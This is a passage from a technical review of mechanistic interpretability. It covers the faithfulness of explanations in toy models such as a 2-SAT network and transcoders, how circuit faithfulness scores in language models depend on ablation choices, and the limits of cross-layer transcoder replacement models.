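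Although the symbols match perfectly, replacing the parser changes about 4 per cent of the model's answers. The map γ₁ inserts one standard vector for each clause and an average vector at the other positions. The model's own vectors also contain some information about earlier clauses, and the second layer seems to use some of it. Replacing the first two steps together changes fewer answers than replacing the parser alone, because the explanation's second step doesn't use the missing information.

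### Two descriptions of the same neurons

A list gives the assignments that turn a neuron on, and a tree can also include assignments that keep it off. The trees match the neurons more closely than the lists but match the model's answers less closely.

The simpler description matches the model's answers so well because the published lists together cover all 32 assignments. An explanation that answers "satisfiable" exactly when at least one of the 32 assignments works is always right, so it can disagree with the model only when the model is wrong. The model errs on about 0.24 per cent of formulas, which is consistent with the limit of 0.29 per cent.

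Any other correct method would match the model's answers exactly as often as the lists do. Textbook algorithms, for example, solve 2-SAT by following chains of implications. They never try assignments one by one and have nothing in common with the 34 neurons. The 0.29 per cent therefore confirms that the model is good at 2-SAT, but it is hardly evidence about how the model does it.

The trees do worse on answers because, for some satisfiable formulas, they leave every neuron off. For example, a formula might be satisfied by exactly two assignments, TFTTF and FFTFF, where TFTTF makes the first, third and fourth variables true and the others false. According to their trees, neuron 96 responds to TFTTF unless FFTFF also satisfies the formula, and neuron 499 responds to FFTFF unless TFTTF also satisfies the formula and FFTTF does not. Both are therefore off for this formula, as are the other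 32 neurons, so the explanation wrongly answers "unsatisfiable".

The model can still get such a formula right, because it adds activations instead of checking only whether each neuron is on. Five neurons at 0.4 contribute about as much as one neuron at 2, but all five count as off in the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes relies on several moderately active neurons. The trees may therefore be accurate about individual neurons and still lose information that the last step needs.

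The 18.2 per cent disagreement is also higher than the error rate for individual neurons, because the test requires all 34 neurons to match at once. If mismatches in different neurons were independent, an error rate of about 0.6 per cent per neuron would produce it, compared with about 1.1 per cent for the lists. Larger trees did not predict the neurons much better than trees with four end points.

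Under the definition of an ε-accurate explanation, the trees do better than the lists, with a worst result of 18.2 per cent against 30.9 per cent. This ranking seems right if the aim is to predict what the neurons do. The lists are better for someone who wants only a short program that gives the model's answers, though an ordinary 2-SAT solver would work equally well.

### Stronger signals and corrupted clauses

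The replacement results for the neurons depend on a choice in the concretisation map, γ₂. A neuron counts as "on" above 0.5, but γ₂ turns "on" into an activation of 2. When Palumbo and colleagues removed this amplification, replacing the first two steps changed up to 13.5 per cent of the answers for the lists and 24.9 per cent for the trees.

The arithmetic of the last step explains this. An activation of 2 adds about 6 to the score for "satisfiable", which is enough to cancel the opposing signal from the attention heads. An activation of 0.5 adds only about 1.5, so roughly four neurons would have to be on together to have the same effect. The amplified map effectively turns the model's last step into an exact OR, so the replacement tests give the same figures as running the whole explanation alone. Real neurons are often weaker, with one averaging about 1.5 for formulas that its main assignment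 satisfies, so the low replacement figures result partly from the map.

Another experiment shows why researchers need the cumulative tests. Palumbo and colleagues used the decision trees for the neurons and damaged their explanation by giving each clause from the parser a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one. With ten clauses per formula, this should affect about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, of formulas.

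| Step | Component test, before | Component test, after | Prefix test, before | Prefix test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.004% | 9.42% | 0.004% | 9.55% |
| Neurons | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Final answer | 0.43% | 0.43% | 1.28% | 3.15% |

(The two parser figures differ slightly because each test drew its own random clauses.)

The component tests for the later steps do not change, because they start from the model's own activations and never receive a corrupted clause. The prefix tests detect the damage at every step. About 9.5 per cent of formulas contain a wrong clause, but disagreement in final answers rises by only about 1.9 percentage points, so roughly four out of five damaged formulas still end with the same answer. Adding up the component errors gives an upper bound of 28 per cent on the share of formulas with disagreement.

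### When agreement depends on rounding

The 2-SAT explanation works with symbols, so two states are either the same or different. Many explanations work with continuous numbers, which almost never match exactly. Palumbo and colleagues faced this problem in their second case study, the network for modular addition that Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023. The network adds two numbers a and b as if on a clock with 113 hours.

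The explanation has three steps. First, the network represents a and b as angles, using cosines and sines at five frequencies. It then uses trigonometric identities to compute the cosine and sine of the combined angles. Finally, for each possible answer c, it adds five cosines that all equal 1 when c is the right answer, and picks the c with the highest total.

Palumbo and colleagues round the values to three decimal places for the first step. For the second, they count two states as equal if both lead to the same output, whether fed into the rest of the explanation or the rest of the model. The explanation then matches the model on every test input. If they instead round the values after the second step to one decimal place, it fails on every test input. The first step also fails every time without rounding.

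The perfect score after the second step is therefore weak evidence about the network's internal values. If the rule ignores every internal difference that doesn't affect the output, testing internal states is nearly the same as testing outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule removes irrelevant variation but also makes the comparison a weaker check on what happens inside the network.

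A failure after rounding is also hard to interpret. Rounding to one decimal place makes 0.249 and 0.251 different, although they differ by only 0.002, but makes 0.26 and 0.34 equal. All ten of the explanation's numbers at this step must also match. A tolerance on the distance between the two states avoids both problems, and the distance shows how large the mismatch is. These are good reasons to define compositional faithfulness through a distance when the values are continuous.

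In this case study, α and γ are linear maps learned from data. Requiring them to be linear helps the tests reject wrong explanations. For example, the program discussed earlier compares the reciprocals of two digits, and the wrong explanation is that it compares the digits directly. If the maps are unrestricted, α can turn 1/x into x and the explanation passes. But a straight line meets the curve of 1/x in at most two points, so a linear α can be right for at most two of the nine digits.

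### A transcoder that memorises an input

In both case studies, researchers chose the steps of the explanation and fitted only some parts, such as the decision trees, to data. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) examines an explanation produced entirely by training. The results are preliminary, and Olah asks readers to treat them like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

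The model is a single layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It can do so with two simple units per number, where ReLU(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, some of the numbers in each list are random values between −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. A transcoder trained on the layer's inputs and outputs finds almost exactly these units, so in this setting a close match in outputs leads to the right mechanism.

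Olah then makes one input appear again and again. This input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. In the case that the note examines most closely, p makes up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learns a feature that detects p and writes out the answer for it:

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b),

where the first p is the list of numbers that the feature adds to the output, and λ and b are learned constants. The layer itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model has not.

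The memorising feature forms because of the pressure to keep few features active. The ordinary units need three active features to handle p, and the memorising feature needs only one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of this pressure, and found that their product determines whether the memorising feature forms.

For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the sum p · x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes out exactly p. The three ordinary features must then be inactive on p, or the output would be too large. Olah found that they had shifted to stop responding to p. Suppose the first now responds to x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. On an input with a single 1 among the first three numbers, they still give the right answer. But if the first two numbers are 1 and the third is 0, the memorising feature is off and the transcoder returns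 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. The average error stays small as long as such inputs are rare.

Olah's proposed remedy compares slopes as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table that lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value layer, raising the second number in p affects only the second output. The memorising feature raises all three outputs when any of the three inputs rises, so its Jacobian is wrong at p even though its output is right. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference during training. Computing the full table would be very expensive, so Olah compares only its effect on a random direction v,

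‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²,

which on average gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. With this term, the memorising feature disappears, although the features for the three repeated numbers remain slightly distorted.

A transcoder could game the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change its slopes with little loss of sparsity. Olah expects that further penalties could discourage this. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones that are by-products of the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce the by-products too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured Jacobians in the language model Gemma 3 and also found little to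 gain from a perfect match.

Tests of transcoders are limited because researchers usually do not know which mechanism the transcoder should find. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model built as a testbed, whose true features are known. Its transcoder predicted the layer's output with a normalised squared error of only 0.01. But the directions in which its features write to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. This corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder had a larger error, 0.038, and a lower similarity, 0.465. The transcoder therefore did better on both measures, but its features still differed substantially from the true ones despite an almost perfect match in outputs.

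### Counting rival explanations

When a network is small enough, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count how many pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this for networks that compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The paper tries both usual ways of finding an explanation.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the circuit computes. For an XOR network, the search found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation. One circuit can have several interpretations because activations are not labelled "true" and "false". Suppose a neuron's activation is the average of two inputs, a and b, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The neuron computes "a or b" if only 0 counts as false,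 and "a and b" if only 1 counts as true.

The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that could implement it. This search uses interventions, so a candidate needs the right internal states as well as the right outputs. It still found 159 ways to map algorithms onto the XOR network. The number of competing explanations also grew with network size.

XOR, however, is easy for a circuit to match by chance. Its two binary inputs have only four combinations, which allow only 16 yes-or-no functions. If every circuit in a network computed one of these functions at random, about one in 16 would compute XOR. Harder tasks should rule out more circuits, though larger networks also contain more candidates. The paper reports 3,209 valid circuits in an experiment with images of handwritten digits, so rival circuits also occur in tasks with many more possible inputs.

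Other researchers have since tried to break such ties by testing circuits on inputs far outside the training data. They trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and again found several circuits with perfect accuracy. Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit sometimes disagree with the network, but did not clearly separate the two best. Using much larger inputs, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1, did not clearly separate them either.

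The result also depended on the network's training. The first network was trained on noisy inputs, which gave it some guidance on how to handle inputs between and beyond the four standard ones. The second was trained with almost no noise, and its circuits ranked differently depending on the test, with one coping better with noise and another with large inputs. Some circuits solved the task better than the full network under noise. If training doesn't constrain a network's behaviour on some inputs, a circuit may match that behaviour only by chance.

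Interventions were more informative, but only within the normal range of activations. Changing neurons that the circuit shares with the network gave slight support to one of the two leading candidates. Extreme values did not help distinguish the circuits, because the neurons' outputs level off and nearly every circuit then responds similarly. Extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits made every circuit fail, which suggests that the omitted neurons were more relevant than the explanations implied.

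Finally, the researchers swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the neurons outside a circuit could produce the behaviour without it. This singled out one set of neurons as the ones that mattered. It did not establish how those neurons work together, because several versions of the circuit with the same neurons but different connections still had identical scores.

### From small networks to language models

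A single small model is enough to refute a general claim. The 2-SAT experiment shows that the explanation with the closer outputs doesn't always have the closer internal states, and the absolute-value transcoder shows that a transcoder can match a layer on its training data without using the same mechanism. These experiments don't measure how often such failures occur in large models, because the rates depend on the task, the network and the training.

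Much of the method doesn't scale either. A network with n components has 2ⁿ subsets of components. That is 16 for four neurons, but about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, which is too many to check. Unlike ordinary text, the 2-SAT task also has a definite right answer for every input and a ready-made vocabulary of clauses and assignments.

Palumbo and colleagues sketch how their tests could apply to part of a large model, the 26-head circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They did not carry out the evaluation, because measuring a component's error requires an explanation that specifies what the component should output, and the published explanation leaves key points open. These include how the model combines the signals of several heads that do the same job, and whether the signal that suppresses the repeated name identifies the name itself,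 its position, or both.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the rival circuits it tested were not functionally interchangeable. If they had been interchangeable samples of the same underlying mechanism, their number would matter little.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies the counting approach to pre-trained language models from three families. It tests every subset of the small group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer, rather than searching the whole model. Other subsets can often serve the same function when the model gives an answer with little confidence, and less often when it is confident. The number of alternative explanations can therefore vary between questions within the same model.

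## Circuits in language models: scores that compare outputs

In a large language model, researchers can rarely compare an explanation with the model after every step. Instead, they usually propose a circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. The circuit consists of the model's own components, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's description of them. It indicates whether those components are enough to produce the outputs, but not what each one does.

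### How a circuit gets its score

For the earlier sentence "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it is 4 in the full model, 0 with every component ablated, and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers (3.4 − 0)/(4 − 0), or 85 per cent, of the difference.

Two other common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's and the model's next-token probabilities, and answer agreement, which is how often the two choose the same answer. The measures can conflict. If the logit difference is 4 in the model and 0.1 in the circuit on every sentence, the two always choose the same answer, but the circuit recovers only 2.5 per cent of the model's logit difference.

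Researchers often use 85 per cent as a pass mark. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least that much, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same threshold to pick the smallest sufficient circuit in each of four models. The threshold has no upper limit, so the 149 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured for circuits from one discovery method would pass, even though it is further from 100 than a failing score of 80. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues point out that one common summary of scores across circuit sizes rewards scores above 100 per cent, while another penalises them.

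A circuit's score also depends on how the zero point is set. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits of MLP neurons while leaving all attention heads and the layers before layer 16 intact. But it takes its zero point from a model with every head and neuron ablated, so a circuit with no neurons could still score above zero.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

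The 26-head circuit from the earlier examples is the best-known circuit in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It handles sentences like the one above, where the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They report that the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice and outputs the remaining name. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Inhibition heads steer later heads away from "John", and name-mover heads copy the name they attend to.

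To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contain three different names. The average keeps the information that a name should come next but not which name. They left the MLP layers intact. The model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of it, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

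They also found that ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads took over. A good score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the model can use. To test for completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when the heads were a random selection or a whole class, such as the name movers. But using a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference.

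They compared this circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit was closer to the model, differing by less than 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing random heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

Later work shows that backups also distort the apparent importance of individual heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers by themselves, the measured effect was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they also held later heads at their normal values so that these could not compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

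### How the test affects the score

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small variations. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the sentence instead of at the positions the circuit specifies. The number of sentences in the average also affected the score.

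The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65/2.05, or about 80 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average 187.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* divides first, so its pass mark of 85 per cent is not comparable with their 87 per cent.

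Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues studied a small hand-compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection if ablation replaces its signal with zero, because that destroys the information, but can leave it out if ablation uses the signal from another input, because that changes nothing. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all of them recovered it perfectly once it was defined by the same kind of ablation as the algorithms used. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation and the measure.

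Later results confirm that the choice between testing components and testing connections affects a circuit's score, though not always in the same direction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying tokens in five language models. The core shared by these circuits had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 when only the selected connections were kept intact. Keeping every outgoing connection from the same components raised the accuracy to between 0.51 and 0.99, with a gain of 85 percentage points in the largest model. Testing whole components can therefore raise a circuit's score through connections that are not part of the circuit.

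Miller and colleagues also found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts, and concluded that the indirect-object circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. Wu and colleagues trace such extremes to division by small numbers. They saw large swings even after finding a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over different prompts was not the main cause. When the model's own effect on a prompt was small, the relative error tended to be largest and the absolute error smallest. Division by small numbers explains the extreme scores better than it explains the spread among the middle half of the prompts, whose scores still spanned up to 50 percentage points in Miller and colleagues' tests.

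### When scores disagree about which circuit is better

A score that depends on the test could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked this by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. Each circuit received two numbers:

- F, the validation score, is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on 100 prompts, so higher is better;
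- Q, the held-out behaviour, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model on 100 other prompts.

For the task that asks for a year later than a given one, Q is instead the share of answers that are late enough. They computed F under three kinds of ablation but always computed Q by resampling, which uses activations from other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

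To rule out faults in discovery methods, they made the circuits themselves. They took a published circuit and swapped some of its parts for an equal number from outside it, from a single part to 75 per cent of the circuit. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
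| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the later-year task, F with zeros ranked pairs of circuits no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half of them. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit it ranked higher had a Q 25.5 points lower on average than the other circuit.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits produced by four automated discovery methods, again pairing circuits of equal size from the same method. These are the results for the same four tasks, with F also computed by resampling.

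| Method | How it selects connections | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | does the same at several steps between two inputs | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | tests removing connections one at a time | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

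Most of the losses here are small. Q is measured on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so when each prompt has a single answer, one point is three answers out of 300. The rates include every reversal, however small, and some reversals are probably sampling noise. But noise cannot explain losses as large as those with zeros on the later-year task, and changing the measure did not remove the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on these tasks, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. The loss was at least five points in 144 of those cases.

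Calling one circuit worse also assumes that Q is the right standard, and Q itself compares outputs after an ablation. When both numbers use resampling, a reversal means that KL divergence on one set of prompts and answer agreement on another rank the circuits in opposite orders. Neither number compares a component with a description of it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

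Their evidence about components is indirect. They included ten small models whose mechanisms were known in advance, and the known circuits had a Q of 97.3 to 100 per cent. Replacing more of a known or published circuit generally lowered Q. For the indirect-object circuit, changing a fifth of the connections lowered it from 99 to 66 per cent. But in one of the ten models, the known circuit had a Q of 97.3 per cent, while the circuits that EAP-IG found averaged 99.8. A circuit that differs from the true one can therefore have a higher Q.

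Geng and colleagues suggest that ablation causes misranking by changing the inputs of the components that remain. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replaced signals, whether or not it resembles what the intact model does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and in which the circuit ranked higher by F was at least half a point lower on Q. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration made the circuit with the higher Q rank higher by F as well, on both sets of prompts.

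This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the reversals, but the success rate somewhat overstates the support for the explanation. A pair of circuits has only two possible orders, and the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Restoring every signal would also turn both circuits into the full model, so a large restoration provides little evidence about the circuits. The small restorations are more convincing. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals, typically the missing inputs of a single component, was enough.

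### Reproducing a model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues found that circuits from three automated methods, like the 26-head circuit, fail to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. With averages as replacements, the four kinds of circuit agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The automated circuits missed most of the errors even though all three methods were set up to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes.

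The gap between a circuit's match rates on correct and wrong answers may arise partly because errors are rare and partly because the wrong answer tends to score only slightly above the right one. GPT-2 small makes so few errors on the indirect-object sentences that a discovery method has few to use. But the gap also appeared on science questions where Gemma-2 got 38 per cent of the discovery examples wrong. A circuit with 1 per cent of Gemma-2's connections matched 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

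When the model's choice between answers is close, a small discrepancy between the circuit and the model can change the answer. On the same science questions, a circuit in a Llama model matched 80 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. Among correct answers that were as close as the errors, it matched only 46.7 per cent, so close calls accounted for the whole gap in this case. For the indirect-object circuits, a gap remained after the same adjustment.

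Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit lacks. Adding heads at 63 selected positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions with the same structure gave at most 41.3 per cent agreement on errors. Shifting the circuit's logits towards the repeated name gave only 20.4 per cent, so the improvement did not come from making the circuit wrong more often in general.

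They also traced how the added heads produce the mistakes. Inside the extended circuit, they replaced the information that these heads take from the object in the sentence, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced. When they held the outputs of the inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects what the inhibition heads do, an influence that the three-step account of the circuit omits. The agreement score showed that something was missing, but they had to intervene on particular heads to identify it.

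### Different circuits for the same task

Discovery methods often return different circuits for the same model and task, partly because the prompts differ. EAP-IG moves gradually from one input to another and gives the gradient at each step the same weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. With this change, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as they did with EAP-IG, and often more.

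Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible.

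Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to be careful about inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D and some other tokens, a model should follow A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits shared only about 38 per cent of their combined connections when the tokens were equally common, and about 37 per cent when they were not.

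Despite these differences, the circuits were nearly interchangeable. Circuits from one sample of prompts were about as accurate on other samples as on their own. Connections that appeared only in circuits for one kind of token, such as rare tokens, improved accuracy on other tokens by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that kind. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

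To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. The circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Low overlap can therefore occur whether a model uses one mechanism or two, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts helps to show which it uses.

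The evidence that all 75 circuits reflect "one mechanism" still comes mostly from comparing outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with common and rare tokens, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swap at least 94 per cent of the time. But these results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activations at the final position probably already contain the answer, so swapping them is close to swapping the outputs. The shared connections are better evidence because they include most of the heads already known for this kind of copying. In one model, they include every head labelled as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next.

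The results do not refute Wu and colleagues, who changed the wording of the prompts as well as the tokens. Different wordings may require different steps. In one case, Wu and colleagues also patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is more direct evidence than low overlap, but it is only one case.

### Uses of output scores and the claims they leave untested

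Output scores remain popular partly because they require no description of any component, only runs of the model with some of its signals replaced. Discovery methods can approximate even these runs. For example, EAP estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can also use the same score to compare hand-made circuits with automated ones, and can apply it to models of very different sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for instance, compare discovery methods on GPT-2 small and on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

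The scores are also often right. In Geng and colleagues' edited circuits, F computed by resampling misranked fewer than 8 per cent of pairs on each of the four tasks in pretrained models. That is accurate enough to discard poor candidates and to narrow 144 heads to a few dozen for closer study. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing scores between prompts, but still find them useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

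For some purposes, comparing outputs is enough. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know how much of it disappears and how much other tasks suffer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score the removal of a circuit by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. If removing a circuit eliminates 90 per cent of the target behaviour and an average of 60 per cent of the others, the score is 0.3. A circuit whose removal eliminates 70 per cent and 10 per cent scores 0.6, so it is the better one to remove even if nobody knows what its attention heads compute.

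A circuit's score leaves several of an explanation's claims about the model untested. It cannot show that the components do the same thing in the intact model, because ablation changes their inputs. It also cannot show that the model relies on these components when others could do the same job. Nor does it test the components' labels, so the circuit would still have scored 87 per cent if Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token".

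"Interpretability in the Wild" gives separate evidence for its labels. For name movers, it calculates what each head would write if it attended fully to a name, and checks whether that name is among the five highest logits. The name was among them in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This test examines a component directly, but it covers only part of what the head does. A head that wrote the name twice as strongly would get the same result, so the description "copies the name it attends to" is not enough to rebuild the head's output to within a tolerance.

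## Rebuilding the components of language models from sparse features and written descriptions

Circuit scores do not measure whether anyone can rebuild a component from its description. In large language models, researchers usually attempt this by replacing a layer with one made of sparse features and then describing the features in words.

### One layer at a time, or across layers

Let xₗ be the input to the MLP at layer l of a transformer, and yₗ its output. A per-layer transcoder predicts yₗ from xₗ alone, so researchers can compare it directly with the MLP.

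At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders instead. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer l is therefore a sum over all the layers up to l:

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ,

where aⱼ lists the activations of the features at layer j, and Wⱼ→ₗ contains the vectors they write to layer l.

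Training compares ŷₗ with yₗ at every layer, which is a tighter constraint than matching only the final output. But the prediction for layer 5 may come mostly from features at layer 1, as in the earlier toy model whose cross-layer transcoder skipped an intermediate step. So a close match to layer 5's outputs on ordinary text doesn't show that any part of the transcoder computes what layer 5 computes.

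Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the explanation contains a path of seven consecutive features that all represent Copenhagen. The path is tedious to follow, and one missing feature breaks it. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the path with features at layer 1. However, only the per-layer version shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does use this reinforcement, the shorter explanation omits part of the mechanism.

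The training penalty favours such shortcuts because it depends on how strongly a feature is active and on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have lengths that add up to 4. Computing something early and writing the result to many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using a separate feature for each layer, whether or not the model does it that way.

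Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders are in use. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, and that one widely shared library started with per-layer transcoders and later added cross-layer ones.

### Running the model on its replacement parts

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The results below are for each model's largest transcoder.

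| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

If these errors are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the typical error is larger than the ratio itself. It is the square root of the ratio, or about 0.34 of the size of the signal for the 18-layer model and 0.47 for Haiku.

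Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Features at later layers then receive activations that already contain errors from earlier layers. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so the rebuilt components pass each other values that nobody has tested them on.

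For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The match rate on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test excluded easy tokens. The test also excluded the original model's errors, so it doesn't show whether the replacement would make the same mistakes. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched less often.

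Earlier sparse replacements also reduced model performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer. The model then usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A common score makes this damage look small. Suppose inserting the autoencoder raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.4, while setting the layer's signal to zero would raise it to 10. The autoencoder "recovers" 95 per cent of the loss by this score, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 can undo most of the benefit of a much larger training run.

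### Why adding the error back proves nothing

A replacement model whose answer differs from the original's half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, calculate the error yₗ − ŷₗ at every layer and token position, and add these errors to the replacement as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale activations, to their values in the original run. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly.

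This match holds for any replacement r of a component f, however bad, because r(x) + (f(x) − r(x)) = f(x). Suppose the component squares its input and the replacement doubles it. At an input of 3, the component returns 9 and the replacement returns 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected replacement returns 9. A replacement that always returns 0 would have an error term of 9, so its corrected version would also return 9.

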